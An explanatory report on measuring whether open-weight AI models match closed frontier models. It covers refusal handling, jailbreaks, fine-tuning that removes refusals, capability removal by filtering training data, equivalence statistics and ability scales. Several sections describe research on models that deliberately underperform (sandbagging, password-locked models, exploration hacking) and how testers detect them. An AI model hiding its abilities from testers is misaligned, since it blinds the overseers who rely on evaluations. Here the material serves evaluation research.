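Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80. It scores 40% if testers count refusals as failures and 50% if they exclude them. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) explains that the lower score reflects the model's performance as deployed, and the higher one reflects its performance when it is willing to do the task. Persuasion tests have no common rule for which score to use.

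Leaving refusals out assumes that the refused tasks are no harder than the rest. If the model refuses mainly the most advanced requests, 50% is too high. The model might have succeeded at none of the 20 refused tasks or at all of them, so its score with no refusals would be between 40% and 60%, and a reference model that scores 55% could be better or worse than it.

Testers can narrow that range by getting the model to attempt the refused tasks. Retrying worked for AISI with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals, are less reliable. The public jailbreaks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 often made its answers less detailed, so a score obtained with a jailbreak may still be too low.

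### Why published weights change the question

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the answer, would get it to do so. They note that this definition leaves out abilities that a user with the weights could easily bring out through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen examples).

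Those abilities count for an open-weight model because its users can train it further and share the result. The released version's score is therefore a lower limit on what users may obtain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the whole range of modified versions that might follow a release, and treats testing deliberately fine-tuned versions as a necessary step before release.

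The same reasoning leads to a strict definition of removal. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) considers every modification *a* that an attacker could make within a budget *B*, and every test format *f*. If *M*(*a*, *f*) is the modified model's score, the developer has removed the capability only if

max *M*(*a*, *f*) ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold fixed in advance and the maximum covers all such modifications and formats. The edit must also cost the model no more than a set amount of its other abilities. An ordinary benchmark score gives *M* for one format and no modification. A low score is therefore compatible with a high maximum, and any claim of removal has to state the budget.

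### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate that maximum before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss 120B in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

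The researchers made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests. They made others by giving the model suitable tools and training it further in biology or hacking, mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not release any of them.

They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 model. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a determined user might get from the public version. For hacking, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also tested three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without training them further.

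Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On one test with long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the estimated human expert level of 20%. Treating the zero as a measure of the model's ability would have put it far behind rivals whose refusals the testers had worked around.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 by three to five points.

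Fine-tuning hardly improved hacking performance. The score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss performed at or below o3's level. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

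OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The company also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

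The study's main limitation is that only gpt-oss got the extra training. Its real advance over open-weight rivals was therefore smaller than the study showed, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk. But the researchers may have underestimated how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't add back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

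They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models. A series of open-weight models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

### How well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning misses a hidden ability only if they already know the model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore full performance without the password.

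A few good examples often recovered most of the model's hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor examples worked less well, however many the researchers used, and so did examples the model couldn't imitate well. When the researchers had no good examples but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked.

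*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the problem harder by setting two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and the other team had to identify those two. The second team read transcripts, tried prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't underperforming. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

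Training on one correct example from the affected test restored the full performance of every model that was deliberately underperforming. But some of the other models also improved with training, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

That ambiguity matters less to someone comparing an open-weight model with the frontier, because a person who downloads the model can get the higher score whether the training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one. It matters more to an investigator who wants to know whether a developer, or the model itself, has misled the testers.

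The kind of training matters, though. In the experiments by Taylor and colleagues, neither training against refusals nor training on other tests restored performance. But Greenblatt's team found that training on examples from one group of problems also improved performance on others. The results probably differ because Greenblatt's models were underperforming on the training problems too, while Taylor's models were already doing their best on the other tests, so training on those tests had no underperformance to correct.

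Reinforcement learning can fail altogether, because it strengthens good answers only if the model sometimes produces them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that consistently avoided good answers on particular tasks. In several of them, performance stayed flat or fell during reinforcement learning. Training on correct examples then restored it within about 100 steps, and in one case within ten.

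That remedy requires correct examples. Testers can easily write them for school maths but may struggle with tasks that few experts can solve, which are often the ones that separate frontier models.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which could in principle have missed a hidden ability. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on another model's successful solutions to hacking challenges, but it did not improve. That is some evidence that gpt-oss had no hidden hacking skill, although it may have been unable to imitate those solutions.

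### When the knowledge is missing

A model needs more fine-tuning when it never learned the knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and these models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The strictest version of the filter discarded 8% to 9% of the documents, with no visible harm to the models' unrelated abilities.

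This is the best evidence that removal can last, but it has limits. The further training took about 17 hours on two GPUs, a tiny fraction of the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The models were small and not especially capable. They could also use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them, so a search tool could make up for much of what the filter had removed. None of the safeguards in the study held when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

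Filtering out only part of the data may have very little effect. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss but not for its closed o4-mini. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Without tests that show a lasting gap, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore only weak evidence of one.

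### Safeguard settings in CAISI's comparison

Model-level safeguards are refusals that a developer trains into the model's parameters. System-level safeguards are separate programs, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home gets only the trained refusals and can remove them.

For its capability tests, CAISI ran the closed models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. It tested no version of any model with its refusal training removed. AISI similarly compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, with a Claude Mythos 5 that had its safeguards disabled (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

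CAISI tested all the models without outer filters, and all could still refuse. Members of the public who use Opus 4.8 do face filters, so its score may overstate what they can get from it. GLM-5.2's score may understate what its users can get, because they can remove its refusals or train it further. The results are reasonable for comparing the models as released, but they may overstate the advantage an attacker would gain by choosing the closed model.

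The size of that error depends on the task. It is probably small on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 refused nothing in the ten tasks that CAISI checked. Judging by gpt-oss, it could be large in biology. But CAISI measured only how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, not whether its answers were right.

Removing refusals from GLM-5.2 alone would create the opposite bias, because Opus 4.8 might still decline some tasks. A test of maximum ability needs versions of both models without refusals, as OpenAI had in its biology comparison. Outsiders can make such a version of an open-weight model themselves, but they need the developer's help for a closed one. The same is true of fine-tuning. If testers fine-tune only the open-weight model, they learn what its users could achieve, but not whether it has more potential than the closed one.

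### Kimi K3.1 Pro's filtered training data

Moonshot AI says it deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. According to Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), Moonshot had noticed this ability growing as it trained the model on more tasks. It traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

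Moonshot then measured the effect of the filtering on an unpublished test, in which a model must write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, while a build trained without the filtering solved 90.5%. Few developers publish this kind of comparison, which is much more informative than the released model's score alone.

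Allowing three attempts per task can make the filtering's effect look smaller than it is. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the two scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of 43% and 54%, a gap of about 12 points rather than 9.5. Still, the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the unfiltered build's 57-point gain over the earlier Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test.

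These figures measure the two builds as Moonshot trained them, not what the released model would score after someone else trained it on security tasks. That score could exceed the unfiltered build's 90.5%, because Moonshot did not train that build to be as good at hacking as possible.

Research on other models supports guesses in both directions about whether further training would make K3.1 Pro better at hacking. The filtered biology models resisted further training, but O'Brien's team had filtered their data from the beginning. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already write some exploits, and it still solves four fifths of Moonshot's tasks. It seems to lack practice more than basic knowledge, and further training provides practice. gpt-oss gained almost nothing from extra training in hacking, but its failures were mostly general, and K3.1 Pro is a far stronger programmer.

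Training a model as large as K3.1 Pro is also expensive, because it takes far more hardware than training a small one. That would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group, and once one group published an improved version, anyone could download it. Some attackers may not need to do this training, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, according to Constantin.

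Moonshot could answer the question by giving its released model and the unfiltered build the same further training, with a stated budget, and testing both on new tasks. If the gap closed quickly, the filtering would have provided little protection. Outsiders can train the released model themselves, but they have neither the unfiltered build nor the exploit test, so they can't tell how much of the missing 9.5 points they have recovered.

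## Deciding from the scores whether two models are level

After dealing with leaks, hosting, settings and refusals, testers still have to decide what a difference between two scores means. On FrontierScience, CAISI measured 74.5% for GLM-5.2 and 79.5% for Opus 4.8. That five-point difference isn't statistically significant (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.24). But this doesn't show that the two models are level at science, because the same scores are compatible with GLM-5.2 being 12 points worse or 2 points better.

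A non-significant result can mean that no important difference exists or that the test was too small or noisy to find one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). Asking fewer questions makes such a result more likely, so anyone who wants two models to look level would benefit from running a poor test. A claim that two models match instead needs a test in which the tester assumes that they differ by an important amount and checks whether the data rule that out.

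### The equivalence margin and the two tests

Let *d* be the open-weight model's measured score minus the reference model's, in percentage points. Let SE be the standard error of *d*, the typical size of the error due to chance. The equivalence margin, *m*, is the largest difference that the tester will count as no difference.

A non-inferiority test checks whether the open-weight model could be worse by *m* points or more. The tester rules this out if

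(*d* + *m*) / SE > 1.645.

With this cutoff, a model that is truly *m* points worse has only a 5% chance of passing. An equivalence test also has to rule out that the open-weight model is better by *m* points or more, which requires

(*m* − *d*) / SE > 1.645.

Statisticians call the pair "two one-sided tests". A model passes both if the 90% confidence interval, *d* ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. Drug regulators apply the same method more strictly when they compare a new medicine with an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires a 95% interval, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and halves the chance of wrongly passing.

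A company that wants to replace a closed model needs to show only non-inferiority, because it won't object if the new model is better. A developer who wants "similarly safe or safer" status under the EU's Code of Practice needs to show instead that its model is not more capable than the reference by *m* or more. A claim that two models are at the same level requires showing both.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, using a margin of ten points. Four models did significantly better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, so the two versions still counted as equivalent.

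### GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.8

To apply these tests to CAISI's table, a reader can treat its ± figures as standard errors. The captions of CAISI's charts describe the error bars that way. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* right-or-wrong questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 91.4% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, that gives 2.0 points, which matches the figure in the table.

If the tester has only the two total scores, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). These are the results for five of CAISI's nine benchmarks with a margin of five points:

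| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Difference | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | +0.5 | −4.2 to +5.2 | Non-inferior, not quite equivalent |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | −5.0 | −12.0 to +2.0 | Undecided |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | −9.1 | −16.0 to −2.2 | Worse, by an uncertain amount |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | −11.8 | −15.9 to −7.7 | Worse by more than the margin |
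| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | −19.0 | −28.9 to −9.1 | Worse by more than the margin |

On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 answered one more question correctly than Opus 4.8. The non-inferiority test gives (0.5 + 5)/2.83 = 1.94, which passes. The opposite check gives (5 − 0.5)/2.83 = 1.59, which narrowly fails, so it doesn't rule out that GLM-5.2 is more than five points better. Under the European Medicines Agency's stricter rule, the non-inferiority test would narrowly fail too.

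The shortfall on PortBench is much clearer. It is more than three times its standard error, and would still be significant if the true standard error were 50% larger.

### How to justify a margin

The five-point margin in that table is only an illustration, and a different choice would change the results. GLM-5.2 would no longer pass on GPQA-Diamond with a margin of three points, and it would pass on FrontierScience with a margin of 13. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants the margin fixed before the trial and strongly discourages changing it afterwards. It also rejects choosing an arbitrary margin just because a trial of affordable size could meet it.

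Developers of language models often skip this step. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with the task-by-task results a reader would need to run the test.

A company can derive a margin from its costs. Suppose an open-weight model saves $3 per task and each extra failure costs $60 of staff time. A five-point drop in the success rate then costs 0.05 × $60 = $3 per task, which cancels the saving, so the margin should be below five points.

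Medical researchers disagree somewhat about such reasoning. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests considering a new treatment's advantages when deciding how much worse it may be. The European Medicines Agency doesn't accept a wider margin for advantages that a trial hasn't yet demonstrated. A published price is a known advantage, so the company's calculation seems fair, but a vague hope that the open-weight model will be easier to customize would be a poor reason to accept a lower score.

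A government has no such price to work from, but it can set the margin by converting a lag it would tolerate into points. If closed models gain two points a month on a test and a two-month delay would not change any decision, the margin is four points.

When the choice of margin is debatable, testers can report results for several. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight models near the top of its scale using a five-point margin, then repeated the tests with margins of three and seven.

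### When a test can't reveal a difference

The margin also has to be small compared with the differences that the benchmark can show. In CAISI's table, the five models' scores on GPQA-Diamond range from 90.4% to 95.5%, so a five-point margin is almost as wide as the whole range. GPT-5.4 mini, a budget model, scored 87% in CAISI's earlier evaluation, four points below Opus 4.8. With enough questions, it could pass as non-inferior to Opus 4.8 under that margin.

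Drug regulators call this problem a lack of assay sensitivity, meaning that a trial could not have detected a difference even if one existed. The European Medicines Agency warns that it makes treatments look more alike than they are. This hurts a company trying to show that its drug is better, but helps one trying to show that its drug is equivalent. It also helps anyone claiming that an open-weight model matches the frontier, because an easy test, a faulty answer key or a harness that hinders every model tends to shrink the gap in scores.

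In drug trials, the best safeguard is a third group of patients who receive a placebo. An AI tester can similarly include a model known to be weaker than the reference and check that the benchmark separates the two. PortBench passes a similar check, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored more than 17 points above Opus 4.8.

### What a standard error covers

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes two things that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the test's own questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that the test could have been drawn from. The usual formula for a confidence interval suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular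 test when there is too little evidence to say that they differ on similar questions in general.

A claim that a model matches the frontier in science or hacking is about generalized accuracy. The Code of Practice's comparison of scores on chosen benchmarks could arguably be about either generalized accuracy or accuracy on those benchmarks alone. NIST recommends that evaluators say which they mean. It also shows that a statistical model of each question's difficulty can narrow the interval, but this requires extra assumptions.

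The usual formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all its questions wrong. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points, and a formula that allows for the grouping gives 1.34. The second formula adds a term for questions in the same group:

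SE² (grouped) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of questions within the same group. If a test has 20 groups of five and a model always gets all or none of a group right, its 100 questions tell the tester no more than 20 would.

Grouping can change conclusions even on a large test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. Four gaps were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably, and this rose to six after Kotawala allowed for grouping by subject.

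### Repeated runs

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. If testers run each of *n* questions *K* times and average the results, the variance of the final score (its squared standard error) is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*,

where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only the second part. In an example of Miller's in which questions range evenly from impossible to certain, *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Running each question four times then halves the variance, and even an unlimited number of runs would cut it by only two thirds.

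Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as if they were answers to different questions. CAISI seems to have done something like this in its maths results. It reports GLM-5.2's score on OTIS-AIME as 98.6 ± 0.8, but the test has only 30 problems, which would give a standard error of about two points. An error of 0.8 is consistent with 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven attempts at each problem. If the model tends to fail on the same problems each time, 0.8 understates the uncertainty about how it would score on similar problems.

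The ± 0.9 for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench looks too small for a similar reason. An interval that narrow would be about right for almost 2,000 independent results, but the benchmark has only 41 tasks. CAISI scores each task on 16 "flags" that mark progress towards a full exploit, so three runs of every task would produce 1,968 flag results. These results are far from independent, because a model that gets stuck early misses many flags at once. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 16.7 points on this benchmark, and that gap would still be clear if the interval were considerably wider.

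### Comparing models task by task

When two models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Both usually find the same questions hard, so much of the chance error cancels out. The standard error of the difference becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. For right-or-wrong questions and nearly equal models, it is roughly √(*q*/*n*), where *q* is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right.

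CAISI's assessment lists only total scores, so outsiders can't calculate *q* for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. Suppose GLM-5.2 alone answered eight GPQA-Diamond questions correctly and Opus 4.8 alone answered another seven. The standard error would fall from 2.8 points to just under 2.0, and the 90% interval would shrink to between −2.7 and +3.7 points. GLM-5.2 would then pass the equivalence test at a five-point margin.

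GLM-5.2 would also pass against Mythos Preview, which scored 92.9%. If those two models also disagreed on 15 questions, the interval would run from −4.7 to +1.7 percentage points. Yet Mythos Preview scored 80.1% on PortBench, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score, so a more precise comparison doesn't make an easy test better at separating models.

Kotawala found that, in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one to detect the same difference.

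Question-by-question results can also reveal differences between models with equal scores. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two had identical scores in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A company that switches models may therefore see new failures even if the overall success rate stays the same.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether a copy of a model has got worse. The test counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. The test suits checking a provider or a compressed file, but as Singh points out, failing to find damage doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent.

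### How many tasks a three-point margin needs

The number of tasks depends on the margin, on how often the models disagree, and on how much risk of a wrong answer the tester will accept. Suppose two models are truly equal, and the tester wants an 80% chance of showing it. The required number of tasks is

*n* = *z*² × *q* / *m*²,

with *m* written as a fraction. For non-inferiority, *z* is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487. For equivalence, it is 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926, because the model has to pass two checks and chance can push the result too far in either direction. Singh's published tables use the smaller value for equivalence, so their counts should be about 39% higher.

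| Tasks that only one model solves | Non-inferiority within three points | Equivalence within three points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 550 | 760 |
| 12% | 820 | 1,140 |
| 20% | 1,370 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 2,060 | 2,850 |

The 12% row uses the typical rate of disagreement between a compressed model and its original in Singh's data. Models from different developers probably disagree more often, unless both score near the maximum. If the tester has only total scores and both models solve about 75% of the tasks, the tester needs about 3,570 tasks to show equivalence.

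All these numbers assume the models are exactly equal. If the open-weight model is actually one point worse, only two points of the margin remain, and the non-inferiority test needs 2.25 times as many tasks. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed.

CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified has 489 tasks, the most of any benchmark whose size CAISI states, but still fewer than the smallest number in the table. A single benchmark of this kind can therefore reveal a large shortfall, as PortBench does, but it can rarely establish that two models match to within three points.

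When a test can't be made longer, running each question several times helps it detect smaller differences between models. Miller considers a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, on which answers vary a good deal between runs. The smallest difference it would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten.

### Very small counts

Long, expensive tests often produce only a few results. On "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI report that the most capable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

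Fisher's exact test shows how strong this evidence is. If K3 and the closed model with six successes were equally able, their seven combined successes would be scattered at random among the 20 runs. The chance that K3's ten runs would contain at most one of them is 2.9%. The chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction, which is the p-value, is 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The p-value is about 2% against the model with seven successes and 58% against GPT-5.5, which had three.

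K3 is probably behind the closed model, even though Fisher's test gives a p-value of 5.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples and recommends a Bayesian calculation instead. If every success rate is equally plausible before the test, results of one in ten and six in ten give a probability of about 99% that the closed model is better. The number of completed attacks also leaves out partial progress. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. More runs would help too, since the same success rates over 20 runs per model (two successes against 12) would give a p-value of about 0.2%.

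The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable for samples this small. For one success in ten, it gives a 95% interval from −9% to 29%, although a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 2% to 40%. At a score of 0% or 100%, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. CAISI's table lists GPT-5.5's score on OTIS-AIME as 100.0 ± 0.0, but a model that fails one such problem in 20 on average still has a 21% chance of solving 30 in a row.

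A score of zero needs the same caution. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in 41 tasks. If its true success rate were 7%, it would still fail all 41 about 5% of the time (0.93^41). The result rules out a rate much above 7%, and the strongest models averaged 20 successes in 41, so K3 is clearly behind them. But an attacker who could use K3 on 100 similar flaws might still succeed several times.

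### Many benchmarks

Each additional benchmark gives a weaker model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an open-weight model is truly five points worse than the reference on nine benchmarks, and the tester uses a five-point margin on each. The model then has a 5% chance of passing each test and, if the results are independent, a 37% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95^9). With CAISI's published standard errors, GLM-5.2 is non-inferior to Opus 4.8 on four of the nine benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and the three maths contests).

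One remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of tests, which raises the cutoff from 1.645 to about 2.54 for nine tests. Another remedy is to require the model to pass every test, which needs no such correction but can be very strict. If two models are truly equal and each of nine tests has an 80% chance of showing it, the open-weight model passes all nine only 13% of the time. The Code of Practice compares models on every relevant benchmark, so a developer who runs more of them is more likely to fail by chance. Testers can avoid much of this problem by naming one main benchmark or one overall score in advance.

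### Comparing with the best of many models

If testers pick the reference model because it has the highest score, that score probably overstates its ability. The top model on a leaderboard is usually there partly by luck, which won't carry over to new questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models on each one. It measures how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds the same model's score on the whole benchmark, then scales the difference to the benchmark's full size.

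Two of the 173 entries on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard tied for first place with 79.2%, a score that Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were too close together to rank. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. This inflation comes from chance rather than leaked questions, so it affects private benchmarks too.

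An open-weight model will look slightly too far behind when compared with the highest-scoring closed model, because the top score tends to include some good luck. The bias can also go the other way if testers pick the best of many open-weight models. To avoid it, testers can name both models before the test, or choose them on one half of the tasks and compare them on the other half.

Developers can hide some of this selection by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on one platform before a release. If 27 comparisons were independent, the winner's lead would have to exceed 2.9 standard errors to be statistically significant, instead of the 1.645 required for a single comparison. Because versions of one model tend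 to share mistakes, 27 related versions count as only 5 to 19 independent ones in the cases the paper considers.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many undisclosed versions the developer could have tried before a claimed lead stopped being significant. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard, 391 were too small to be significant even if each developer had tested only one version.

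### Errors that more tasks can't reduce

A standard error measures only random variation. If the harness, grader or provider puts one model at a disadvantage, adding more tasks does not reduce that bias. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's reply raised its GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the replies were identical.

CAISI's assessment of 8 July 2026 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, and its joint assessment with AISI two weeks later gives 24%. The tasks were the same, so the difference must come from variation between runs or a change in the set-up, but neither document explains it.

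Testers can allow for such errors by widening the interval by the largest bias they consider plausible. If the set-up might have shifted the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 by three points in either direction, the interval on GPQA-Diamond becomes −7.2 to +8.2, and GLM-5.2 no longer passes with a five-point margin. Its shortfalls on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench remain clear. But if the bias were as large as the roughly ten points that K3 lost in an unsuitable harness, the PortBench interval would reach +0.9 and the shortfall there would no longer be clear. CAISI could then determine whether GLM-5.2 is behind on PortBench only by running both models in another harness.

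## Combining benchmarks and measuring the gap in months

To say how many months an open-weight model is behind, testers need a single measure of ability that covers many benchmarks and several years of closed models. They can't simply average the scores, because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. CAISI and Epoch AI handle missing scores with item response models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes.

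### The one-parameter model

The simplest version assumes that the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) equal the AI model's strength divided by the task's hardness. If the strength is 6 and the hardness is 2, the odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*,

where *θ*, the ability, is the logarithm of the strength, and *δ*, the difficulty, is the logarithm of the hardness. Solving for *p* gives

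*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)) = *σ*(*θ* − *δ*).

Here *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The formula is called "one-parameter" because it describes each task with only one number, its difficulty.

When two models attempt the same task, *δ* cancels out of the comparison. The stronger model's odds are *e*^(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) times the weaker one's, whether the task is easy or hard. This lets testers compare models that have no test in common. Suppose the tasks within each test are equally hard. Model A solves half of test X, model B solves half of test Y, and model C solves three quarters of X and half of Y. C's odds on X are three times A's, and its odds on Y equal B's, so B should have three times A's odds on any task.

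Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties at the start, so a computer estimates them together. It begins with guesses, calculates how probable they make the observed successes and failures, and adjusts all the numbers until those results are as probable as possible. At that point, every model *i* satisfies

Σⱼ (*x*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ) = 0,

where *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the model solved task *j* and 0 if it failed. The number of tasks that the formula expects each model to solve then equals the number it did solve. The same is true of the number of models that solve each task. Two models that attempted the same tasks therefore rank in order of how many they solved, no matter which ones those were.

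Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only differences between abilities mean anything.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale

CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 400 points equal a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess ratings. A gap of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*D*/400), and 200 points are worth a factor of about 3.2. These are the scores from the evaluation of V4 Pro, with 95% intervals:

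| Model | Score | V4 Pro's chance on a task that this model solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 24% |
| V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 57% |

V4 Pro is 199 points below Opus 4.6, so Opus's odds of solving a task are 10^(199/400), or 3.14, times as high as V4 Pro's. On a task that Opus solves half the time, Opus's odds are 1 and V4 Pro's are 1/3.14, or 0.318, so V4 Pro's chance of solving it is 0.318/1.318, or 24%. On a task that Opus solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro's chance is 74%.

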